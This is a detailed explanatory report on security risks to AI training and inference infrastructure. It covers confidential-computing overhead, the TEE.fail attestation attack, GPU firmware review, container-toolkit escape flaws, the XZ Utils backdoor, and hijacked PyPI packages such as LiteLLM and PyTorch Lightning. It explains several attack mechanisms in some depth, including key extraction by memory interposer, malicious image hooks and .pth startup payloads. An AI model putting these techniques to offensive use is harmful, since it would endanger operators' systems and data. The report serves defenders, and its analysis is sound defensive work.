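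Operators have often avoided confidential computing because they expected it to slow their models down. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured its effect on performance on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel CPUs. They ran each workload with the protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs.

| Workload | Throughput lost |
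|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with patched and tuned software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| Running a model on one GPU, with standard SGLang software | 34–39% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the loss in untuned systems comes from sending work to the GPU. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. In one test, the software made about 185 submissions for each step of text generation. The extra 12.3 microseconds per submission added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a whole step in advance and submitting it once. Standard SGLang, a common program for serving models, also lost time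 because the GPU had to wait while each step's output went back to the CPU.

Tuning helps less with training. GPUs in a training job constantly exchange results over NVLink, and encryption cut the bandwidth of those links by 10–18%. A 10% loss of throughput would add about $11 million to the cost of a training run that uses $100 million of computing.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting a low figure, but they also publish the unfavourable results and describe the settings behind each one. Their finding that communication causes the slowdown fits earlier work on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study that identified data transfer between CPU and GPU as an important source of delay. A larger limitation is that they used a single server, so they did not measure the overhead of protecting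 the data that big training runs send between servers.

### TEE.fail

On 28 October 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that undermines the attestation described above. The name refers to trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas such as confidential virtual machines.

The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. They place a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, and use it to watch the encrypted data passing between memory and the CPU. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup built for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. One version fits in a briefcase, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*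 (Goodin, 2025).

The attack works because the CPU's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. An observer can learn which encrypted text corresponds to which known value, and then, without breaking the encryption, recognise those values when the CPU uses them in a secret calculation.

On a fully updated Intel server with Intel's highest trust status, the researchers extracted a key that certifies attestation reports. They could then sign reports claiming that any computer, even one with no protection, was a genuine confidential machine. On AMD's latest servers, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks of this kind.

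The researchers could present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, without extracting any keys from NVIDIA's GPUs, because NVIDIA's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine. A nonce doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can forward the verifier's challenge to the other GPU, which signs a fresh and valid answer. Normally the CPU's attestation would show that the server was not running the software the customer expected. With a forged CPU report, both reports pass verification while the customer's job runs unprotected.

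TEE.fail matters most to customers who rent GPUs from a provider they don't trust, because the provider has the access the attack requires. A company that runs its own servers in a guarded building is much less exposed, although someone could extract a server's key before delivery and use it later. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

The chip makers treated the attacks as outside what their products promise to protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also says physical attacks are out of scope, and an Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the cost of ownership. NVIDIA told him that physical controls, along with protections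 such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs.

Intel's and AMD's technical documents already excluded physical attacks before TEE.fail, so neither company changed its position afterwards. But buyers could easily have thought such attacks were covered. Goodin found that NVIDIA had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and more than a dozen other organisations had made confusing or false claims about the technology.

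### Fixes since TEE.fail

No software update can repair the memory encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption engine in existing CPUs through microcode, the low-level code that a CPU can load as an update. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because the encrypted text changed on every write, but it protected only a small amount of memory. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel discontinued this design partly because of its performance, and considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic.

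The practical response has been to check who controls the machine. Each server CPU has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the report's accompanying certificates. In Sakurai's scheme, a data center operator signs a certificate for each of its CPUs, and the customer checks that the identifier matches one of these certificates. An attacker with a stolen key can still forge reports, but only under the identity of the CPU that the key came from, which the operator has not certified. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests.

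Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, which Sakurai says now ships with its attestation software. AMD gives each registered cloud company its own signing key, so a report shows which company's machine produced it. Customers need to check what their provider offers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by an engineer at a blockchain company, says that Google had no such signature for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines when the post was written, while Microsoft's Azure did.

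These schemes assume that the data center's owner keeps attackers away from the hardware. Sakurai explicitly excludes hardware tampered with in the supply chain and leaves the owner responsible for buying safely. He suggests that owners reset the identity information on new Intel machines, which should make any key stolen before delivery useless.

Attacks on attestation may not always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server CPUs, released in 2021. The researchers ran their own code on the CPU's security processor and extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. As the title suggests, someone with that secret could make a machine appear fully updated when it isn't. Operators should give attestation reports from Milan servers less weight, even when the servers are in a well-guarded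 building.

### When the reference itself is bad

Even if every key is safe and every measurement is accurate, passing attestation shows only that a GPU's firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values. NVIDIA writes the firmware and signs both the firmware and the reference values. If an intruder adds a backdoor in NVIDIA's release pipeline, NVIDIA will publish the altered firmware's measurements as the correct ones. A GPU running that release will then pass attestation only if the backdoor is still in place.

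Firmware with a known accidental flaw can also pass attestation. In April 2025, NVIDIA's public list still included reference values for a GPU driver from 2023, according to an IETF wiki page. Operators need old reference values because they don't update every machine at once, but they should also require a minimum version on each server.

The measurements may also leave out something that affects how the machine behaves. The Ethereum forum post gives the example of ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to an operating system as it starts and can contain small programs. The host supplies these tables to a confidential virtual machine, whose kernel runs the programs with wide access to memory. Researchers have used this to attack AMD's protection. Intel's TDX can measure the tables, but according to the post, Google published no signed reference values for them, so a customer had nothing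 official to compare the measurements with.

Attestation can still expose firmware that someone altered in a warehouse or during an earlier rental, if the hardware measures the altered part. To pass attestation, an attacker has to compromise the vendor's own process, which is usually harder. If someone later discovers a backdoor in a particular version, attestation also lets the operator quickly identify which machines run it.

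Someone outside the company has to examine the vendor's firmware to learn whether it is safe in the first place. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops shared data center designs, started the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) program for this in 2023. The *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* covers the code quality and software supply chain of firmware for processors, network controllers, accelerators and storage devices.

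The vendor hires a reviewer from an approved list. NCC Group, one of these reviewers, says that each review starts with a threat model, which describes what an attacker might try and so determines what the reviewers focus on. For later firmware versions, they can review only the changes. The vendor gets a full report and the public gets a signed short version. IOActive (2026), another reviewer, keeps its full reports confidential.

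The short SAFE report includes the hash of the firmware that the reviewers examined. An operator can therefore use attestation to find out which firmware a device is running, and the report to check whether anyone independent has reviewed that version. This is better than trusting the vendor's signature alone.

However, NCC Group stresses that nobody passes or fails a SAFE review, and a product can complete one with unfixed flaws, so a SAFE report should not be read as a certificate. Until recently, the program also had no list of what good firmware should contain. OCP added device-specific requirements in January 2026 under the name SOLID, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

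Reviews of this kind are better at finding mistakes than deliberate backdoors. Reviewers usually read the source code that the vendor gives them, but an intruder in the build system can add malicious code after that point. Ruling this out requires build provenance, which is evidence that the shipped firmware came from the reviewed source. The Ethereum forum post describes this problem at Google, which signs the startup firmware for its confidential machines and lets customers download it, but doesn't publish the source code, and outsiders can't reproduce the build.

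Reviewers also have limited time. NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra, a small component with public code, for Microsoft during parts of August and September 2023 and produced a 71-page report. Thoroughly reviewing every firmware release for every part of a DGX H100 would take a huge amount of work.

Large customers can do some of the reviewing themselves. Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX software with Intel's help, concentrating on two features. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* says that Google's team read the code by hand, wrote its own bug-finding tools and used AI tools such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that Intel then worked on fixes for the flaws they found. Google sells cloud machines that depend on TDX, so it has a stronger reason to find flaws than a reviewer paid by the vendor. Most AI companies lack the staff or bargaining power to get the same access, but they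 can ask for a SAFE report on each device before they buy it and check that the hash in the report matches the firmware they receive.

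## GPU drivers, system libraries and container images

GPU attestation doesn't cover the kernel driver or the libraries that programs use. Operators protect this software mainly by checking signatures, installing patches and isolating jobs from one another. Each of these measures has failed at least once since 2022.

### How a program reaches the GPU

To multiply two matrices, a training program might call PyTorch, which calls a routine in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. cuBLAS is part of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its GPUs. When the program starts, another library, `libcuda`, calls the kernel driver to reserve GPU memory and set up a command queue. The kernel driver passes much of this work to firmware on a small processor inside the GPU. After that, `libcuda` can write commands to the queue without going through the kernel for every calculation.

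| Part | Where it runs | Privilege | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | In the job's container | That of the job | Open |
| CUDA libraries, including cuBLAS and `libcuda` | In the job's container | That of the job | Mostly closed |
| Kernel driver | In the host's kernel | Full control of the operating system | Open since 2022 for recent GPUs |
| GPU firmware | On the GPU | Controls the GPU; may reach host memory | Closed |

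A malicious CUDA library runs with only the privileges of the job that loads it, but it can still copy the model's weights or subtly change the arithmetic. A malicious kernel driver could read the data of every job on the server.

Administrators can get NVIDIA's GPU driver from their Linux distributor, from NVIDIA's package repository or as a separate installer. On Kubernetes clusters, NVIDIA's GPU Operator can install it on each server automatically. When the driver comes from a repository, the package manager checks the repository's signature before installing it. The driver is a kernel module, which is code that the Linux kernel can add while running, and the kernel can check a separate signature each time it loads the module.

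Linux distributors sign the driver modules they build. But a module has to match the exact kernel version, so many operators compile the driver on their own servers. They sign it with their own private key and add the matching public key to each server's list of trusted keys. If they leave the private key on the server, an attacker who gains administrator rights can use it to sign a malicious module. Operators can avoid this by building and signing drivers on a separate machine.

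A genuine driver can also contain accidental flaws. In May 2026 NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its Windows and Linux drivers, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. One serious flaw affected the kernel layer on both systems. A malicious package in a training job might use a flaw like this to gain more privileges than the job has.

### NVIDIA's stolen certificates

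The Lapsus$ group broke into NVIDIA in February 2022. It threatened to publish everything it had stolen unless NVIDIA made its GPU drivers open source by 4 March, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022). The group leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, which had expired in 2014 and 2018. Over the next few days, criminals signed malware as NVIDIA's, including remote-access tools, cryptocurrency miners and Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from memory. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* notes that all the samples used the certificate that had expired in 2014.

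When Microsoft tightened its rules for kernel drivers in 2016, it kept an exception for drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015 so that older hardware would keep working (Microsoft, 2016). Both NVIDIA certificates were old enough to qualify, so attackers could use them to sign new drivers even though they had expired. Cisco Talos' *Old certificate new signature* describes attackers who used the same exception with other companies' old certificates and forged the signing dates.

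Microsoft removed default trust in this class of drivers only in April 2026. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, blames the old signing program for credential theft because it left driver makers to protect the secret keys themselves. The new policy still allows a list of reputable old drivers, and it begins with an evaluation period of at least 100 hours and two restarts on Windows Server 2025. The period starts again if the server loads a driver that the policy would block, so a server that regularly uses such a driver never gets the protection.

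The stolen certificates were of little use against Linux clusters. A Linux kernel that requires signed modules accepts only keys that its distributor built in or the machine's owner added, and these don't normally include the keys for NVIDIA's Windows certificates. The theft could still have affected an AI company if, for example, an engineer ran malware signed with one of them on a Windows laptop that held passwords for the cluster.

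Stealing the key that signs NVIDIA's Linux packages would be much more serious. An attacker with that key who could also alter the repository, or intercept downloads from it, could send a malicious driver to every server that trusts NVIDIA's packages. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained the key.

### How a malicious image can take over the host

A container can't normally use the host's GPUs. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives it access by adding a step, called a hook, to the container's startup. The hook makes the GPU and the host's copy of `libcuda` available inside the container. It uses the host's copy because `libcuda` must match the host's kernel driver. The hook runs on the host with administrator rights, before all the container's restrictions are in place, and it works with files from the container image. Whoever made the image can therefore supply input to a privileged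 program on the host.

In September 2024, the cloud-security company Wiz found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132). The toolkit checked certain file paths in a container image before using them. A malicious image could change where a path led between the check and the use, so that the toolkit connected the host's entire file system to the container. This access to the host's files was read-only, but it also let the attacker reach the control channel of Docker, a common program for running containers, and use it to start a new container with full privileges.

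Wiz found several cloud providers where the flaw was exploitable. In some cases an attacker could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments. It rated the flaw critical, whereas *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), from Spain's national cyber-security institute INCIBE, lists a score of 8.3 out of 10, which counts as high. The flaw did not affect containers that got GPU access through a newer method, the Container Device Interface.

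NVIDIA's first patch didn't fully fix the problem. Wiz kept the technical details private until NVIDIA had fixed the remaining vulnerability (CVE-2025-23359) in version 1.17.4 early the next year. Even operators who had installed the first patch promptly were still exposed until then.

In May 2025 Wiz reported another flaw (CVE-2025-23266) through the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's hooks inherited settings from the container image. An attacker could use one of those settings to make the hook load a malicious library from the image and run it on the host with administrator rights. The attacker needed only that library and a three-line file of build instructions.

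NVIDIA published a fix in version 1.17.8 in July 2025. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), which reproduces NVIDIA's notice, rates the flaw 9.0 (critical). Operators who couldn't update immediately could turn off the faulty hook. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* lists exploitation as "none", but CISA made it only three days after NVIDIA's notice.

NVIDIA did not plant either flaw, and an outsider would need a malicious image to get into a cluster through one. Wiz points out that the server doesn't need to be on the public internet. An attacker could alter an image in a repository that the operator uses, or trick a developer into running a malicious one. The image could already steal whatever its own job can read, and such a flaw would let the attacker also steal data and models from other jobs on the server, including other customers' jobs.

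On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the toolkit. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives it a score of 8.5, rates an attack as complex to carry out, and says that version 1.19.1 fixes it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no reported attacks. Still, three separate flaws in under two years, two of them of the same kind, suggest that more are likely.

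Other container software has the same weakness. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* reports three flaws in runC, the program that creates containers for Docker and many other systems, that could let an attacker reach the host. All the containers on a server share its kernel, so an attacker can also target the kernel directly. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* describes a kernel flaw, caused by a misplaced exclamation mark, that allowed an ordinary user to escape a container and become administrator.

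### The XZ Utils backdoor

Somebody planted the malicious code in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools whose library, `liblzma`, is on most Linux systems. One volunteer had long maintained the project largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful patches, and over the next two years gained the right to approve changes and publish releases. Meanwhile, other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that the volunteer was too slow and pressed him to share control. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

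XZ Utils versions 5.6.0, released in late February 2024, and 5.6.1, released on 9 March, contained a backdoor, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). The attacker had hidden most of the code in the project's public repository, inside compressed files that looked like test data. The line that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged source code that Linux distributors download and build, so someone reading the repository would not have seen anything that ran the hidden code.

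Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a hidden script added the backdoor to `liblzma` only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package for a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine. Debian and RPM are the two main package formats for Linux software. Freund thinks these conditions were probably meant to make the backdoor harder for investigators to reproduce.

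The attacker targeted remote login over SSH. The SSH server doesn't use `liblzma` itself. But Debian and several other distributions had modified the server to work with systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems, and a systemd library loads `liblzma`. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that SSH uses to check login keys. Other researchers later found that anyone with a particular secret key could then run commands on the server as administrator without logging in.

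Freund, a database developer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that SSH logins on his test systems were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to `liblzma` and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release of version 5.6.0. By then, most distributions that had adopted the new versions had done so only in pre-release editions. Most AI clusters were probably never exposed, because operators tend to use older editions with long-term support.

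Signatures didn't help because the attacker had the authority to publish releases. Replying to Freund, Liguori (2024, *Re*) warned that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and could have altered older releases too. Comparing the release archives with the repository would have exposed the extra line, but such archives routinely contain generated files that are not in the repository, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

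A better-made backdoor could last longer than five weeks. Freund found this one because a slow step in its code delayed logins, a mistake an attacker could have avoided. If the backdoor had reached a widely used stable edition, it could have given the attackers administrator access to every server in a cluster that accepted their SSH connections, without having to escape a container.

### Signed modules and prompt patches

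Requiring signed kernel modules makes it harder for an attacker who already has administrator rights to hide in the kernel. But it would not have stopped the XZ backdoor or the toolkit flaws, because none of them needed a malicious kernel module. A driver with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, as old firmware does. The main burden is staff time, because every kernel update needs a matching signed driver. Without one, the server starts with no working GPUs.

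Patching does more against accidental flaws, and the disruption it causes depends on what needs updating. Operators can update the container toolkit without interrupting running jobs, because its hooks run only when a container starts. To replace the GPU driver, they have to stop every program that uses the GPU and often restart the server. A job on thousands of GPUs must either finish before the update or stop and resume from a checkpoint afterwards.

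Operators also have to wait for their distributor to release fixes. Amazon released the fix for CVE-2026-24260 in its version of Linux on 20 July 2026, 19 days after NVIDIA disclosed the flaw, according to AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026). Operators had more time to patch the exclamation-mark flaw. Kernel developers fixed it on 5 February 2026, four months before the security company Exodus Intelligence published a full technical description on 8 June. Anyone who updated between those dates was safe from attackers who relied on that description.

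There may be too many Linux kernel flaws to keep up with. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 published in 2026 by about the end of September, and warned that distributors were far behind in adding the fixes to their supported versions. The count overstates the danger because kernel developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. But AI systems now find serious flaws in code that people had largely ignored, including one that the company XBOW reported in 2026, so operators should expect more urgent patches.

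Updating quickly also has a risk, because the XZ backdoor reached only people who had installed a very recent version. A sensible compromise is to install security fixes promptly but wait for other people to try new feature releases first. Linux releases with long-term support already work roughly this way, since their distributors add security fixes to older versions of each program.

### Virtual machines instead of containers

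A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor helps separate it from the host. If a malicious image escapes its container inside a virtual machine, the attacker controls that virtual machine but still has to break out of it to reach the host. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier of this kind between customers and says containers alone are not enough.

Google's gVisor is a lighter alternative that handles many of a container's requests itself and passes fewer of them to the host's kernel. It did not fully protect against CVE-2024-0132, because it supports the same NVIDIA toolkit. Wiz could still mount host files in a gVisor container, although the last step of its attack needed changes to work on some systems.

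Virtual machines make a GPU cluster more complicated to run. The operator has to assign each GPU to one virtual machine or share it through NVIDIA's vGPU software, which adds privileged code. NVIDIA's May 2026 patches fixed two flaws in the vGPU component that manages this sharing. Each virtual machine also uses some memory and has its own operating system to patch. A program with direct access to a whole GPU usually runs at close to full speed, but badly configured memory or links between GPUs can slow it down, so operators need to test their own workloads.

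Virtual machines can have escape flaws as well. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* reports one that a researcher found through a contest run by the cloud company Vercel in August 2026. He could read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each altered network packet he sent from inside a virtual machine. The faulty code dated from 2008. The vulnerability number, CVE-2026-99999, looks like a placeholder, so the article's details call for some caution.

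A provider that runs different customers' containers on one server has a strong reason to give each customer a separate virtual machine, because an escape from one container could otherwise expose all of them. The benefit is smaller for a company that trains only its own models, especially if each job takes up whole servers, because a malicious image can already read the job's weights and training data. A virtual machine still makes it harder for the attacker to reach the host's credentials or, through the server's internal channel, its management controller.

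### Approved base images

An operator can also reduce the chance of running a malicious image by checking a few base images, copying them to a private registry and configuring the cluster to run only images built from those copies. Specifying each image by its hash prevents someone from replacing it with another under the same name. These measures would block the most direct way to exploit the toolkit flaws, unless an attacker also altered the private registry or the system that builds the images.

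Under this rule, staff have to rebuild the images whenever a component needs a security fix, and researchers who want a new library may have to wait for approval. If the wait is too long, people will look for ways around the rule. Providers that let customers bring their own images can't apply it, which is another reason for them to use virtual machines.

Approving container images protects only against problems that the approval check can detect. A scanner that looks for versions with known flaws would have passed an image containing XZ 5.6.0 in early March 2024, because nobody had yet reported the backdoor. Smaller images reduce this risk because they contain less software. For example, a backdoor that works through the SSH server can't be used in an image without one. But a training image still needs PyTorch and the many Python packages that come with it.

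## Hijacked machine-learning packages, version pinning and waiting periods

Developers create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new project, often with a name that slightly misspells a popular package's. A careful engineer can avoid those projects, but it is much harder to avoid malware released under the name of a package the team already uses. Since 2022, attackers have done this with several packages common in AI work.

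### When a Python package runs code

PyPI distributes packages in two forms. A source distribution contains source code and a build script, often called `setup.py`. The installer, usually pip, runs that script with the privileges of whoever started the installation. A wheel is already built, so pip only unpacks it and copies the files into place. An operator can stop build scripts from running during installation by telling pip to accept only wheels, but some packages have no wheel for a given system.

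Packages also run code when a program imports them. Python runs a file called `__init__.py`, which normally loads the rest of the package. According to Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* (2026), attackers added 19 lines near the top of this file in one of the malicious PyTorch Lightning releases of April 2026. Those lines started the malware in the background before the genuine code loaded, so it ran even if the import then failed. Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026) warns that importing the package just to check its version number was enough to start the malware.

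A package can run code every time Python starts. During startup, Python loads the `site` module, which reads every `.pth` file in the folder of installed packages. These files usually list extra folders to search, but they can also contain commands, which Python executes. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* notes that the only way to opt out is to start Python with `site` turned off. That also stops Python from finding installed packages in the usual place, so it is no use for a training job.

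The attackers who hijacked LiteLLM in March 2026 published their first malicious version, 1.82.7, at 10:39 UTC. Its malware ran only when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 with a malicious `.pth` startup file, according to FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026). Anyone who installed the second version ran the malware the next time they started any Python program, including pip, even if they never used LiteLLM.

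### torchtriton and an unclaimed name

In December 2022 an attacker used a method called dependency confusion to get a malicious package to PyTorch users without breaking into any of PyTorch's systems. PyTorch publishes nightly builds, which are experimental versions for people who want the latest changes, on its own package index. Those builds needed a package called `torchtriton`, which was on PyTorch's index but not on PyPI. The attacker registered the name on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package there. According to PyTorch, pip gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's index and so installed the attacker's package.

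People who used pip to install a PyTorch nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It ran only when a program imported `triton`, which PyTorch didn't do by default, so some of them probably never triggered it. When it ran, it collected SSH keys, environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to the attacker. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

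PyTorch learned of the attack on the afternoon of 30 December. It renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder package on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. A company that writes its own internal packages is exposed to the same attack if its installers also search PyPI. It can register the packages' names on PyPI or make its installers fetch every package from one internal server.

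### Ultralytics and the build cache

Ultralytics makes a popular library for detecting objects in images. It builds and publishes new versions with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts on GitHub's servers. On 4 December 2024 this process published version 8.3.41, which contained a cryptocurrency miner. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attacker had targeted the build cache.

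A cache holds files from earlier builds, such as downloaded libraries, so that the build system doesn't have to fetch them again. If an outsider can trigger a job that writes to the same cache, the next release may include files that job left there. Those files need not appear in the project's source code, so somebody who read Ultralytics' source before upgrading could have missed the malware, as with the XZ Utils backdoor. PyPI advises projects not to use shared caches when they build releases.

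Users noticed that their processors were unusually busy. The maintainers published version 8.3.42 on 5 December as a fix, but the attacker still had access to the build environment, and the fix contained the same malware, according to Safety's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Targets Ultralytics AI Library*. A clean version came out later that day.

Two more malicious versions appeared on 7 December. This time the attacker uploaded them directly with a PyPI API token, a secret string that authorises uploads in place of a password. Ultralytics had adopted short-lived publishing credentials by then but had apparently never cancelled the older token. HiddenLayer says the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours.

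### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans code and container images for known flaws. Its team disclosed a break-in on 1 March 2026 and replaced its credentials, but didn't cancel all the old ones at once. Aqua says the attackers could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

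On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags to malicious code in the component that projects use to run Trivy on GitHub Actions (Aqua Security, 2026). A tag is a label that the owner of the code can move from one version to another, so even projects that specified an older version by its tag could receive the attackers' code. The Trivy team removed the malicious files about three hours later.

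LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the system didn't pin Trivy's version, ran every step in one shared environment, and permanently kept the token for publishing to PyPI there. A malicious copy of Trivy could therefore read the token. Boost Security found that the scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, including cloud keys and database passwords. On 24 March the attackers uploaded their two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing its source code on GitHub.

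Boost Security checked a sample of the scanning job's logs from 19 to 24 March and found that the job had installed Trivy 0.69.3, a clean version, every time, which leaves a gap in this account. The malicious version was available through other channels, so a developer or another job may have downloaded it, but Boost could not confirm this. Trivy is still the most likely source because the two attacks came five days apart and the attackers left nearly identical taunts in both, signed TeamPCP. Neither LiteLLM nor Boost has identified the machine the attackers took the token from.

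LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, yet attackers used that process to publish another malicious version in October 2026, according to LiteLLM (2026).

### How far the malicious LiteLLM versions spread

PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, blocking further downloads, but accounts differ on how long this took. PyPI's incident report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. InfoQ (2026) also gives about 40 minutes, but counts from when Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch, reported the malware. The different starting point could explain part of the gap but not all of it, because PyPI measured 1 hour and 12 minutes between the first report and the quarantine.

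PyPI's figure fits the other evidence better. If the malicious versions had been available for only 40 minutes, PyPI would have blocked them at about 11:19 UTC. But Boost Security found that a researcher posted a warning on GitHub at 11:48, and PyPI received its first report at about 11:58, according to its figures.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions during the attack. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. The share of installations that received a malicious version was therefore roughly:

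119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute

780 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%

PyPI used this to estimate that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, meaning they took the newest version. The true share may be lower, because the attack happened on a Tuesday, when people probably install more software than the weekly average. FutureSearch counted about 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, a higher rate over a much shorter period.

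Neither count measures how many machines were infected. A contributor to *liteLLM compromised?*, a discussion on Python's official forum, points out that many mirrors (servers that copy PyPI's contents) automatically download every package, sometimes repeatedly. Automated builds also install the same package many times. But one download can infect many machines if it ends up in a shared container image.

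Many of the people affected had not chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. McMahon had only started a helper program in Cursor, an AI code editor, and the program downloaded the newest LiteLLM without asking him.

Suppose that a job installs the newest LiteLLM once a day, at a random time. On the day of the attack, its chance of getting a malicious version was 152 minutes out of 1,440, or about 11%. If a company ran ten such jobs at unrelated times, the chance that at least one of them got a malicious version was:

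1 − (1 − 0.106)¹⁰ ≈ 67%

A cluster that started a fresh installation every hour would certainly have downloaded a hijacked release. Even a short attack is therefore likely to reach a large operator that always installs the newest version.

### PyTorch Lightning

PyTorch Lightning handles much of the routine code in a training program, so it often runs inside the training job. Its main package, `lightning`, is downloaded about 311,000 times a day, according to Snyk. On 30 April 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) reports that they were released 13 minutes apart and that both stole credentials.

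The attackers evidently had permission to publish the package, though it isn't clear how they got that permission. Lightning's normal release process publishes three related packages within seconds, but the attackers published only one. Costa also found that they had uploaded it with a different version of Python. Both facts suggest that they bypassed the release process and uploaded the files from another machine.

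Snyk concludes that the attackers almost certainly used a long-lived PyPI token that the project kept on GitHub. Sonatype blames a compromised publisher account. Costa says the evidence doesn't show whether the cause was a leaked token, a hijacked account or a developer's compromised computer. Lightning AI, the company behind the library, was still investigating the cause when it last updated its advisory on 12 May, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026). Security companies also disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, but Snyk reports that at least one company, Socket, considered it the work of a different group.

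The attackers also seem to have controlled part of the project's GitHub presence. Between 13:13 and 14:07 UTC, users posted four warnings about the malware there, and one of the project's automated accounts closed each within 15 minutes. Similarly, an hour after a researcher posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the attackers used a hijacked account to close it, and they buried the discussion under nearly 300 meaningless comments. An operator who relies on a project's own page for news of an attack may therefore hear about it late.

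OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists the affected package as `pytorch-lightning`, an older name under which people can still install the library. But Snyk and Costa found the malware only in `lightning`. An automated check that relied on the OSV entry alone could miss the malicious package, so operators should search for both names.

On 11 May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the official Python package for using the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM says the attack was part of a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages, and that the malware ran when a program imported the package. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models but was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's servers directly instead of using the package.

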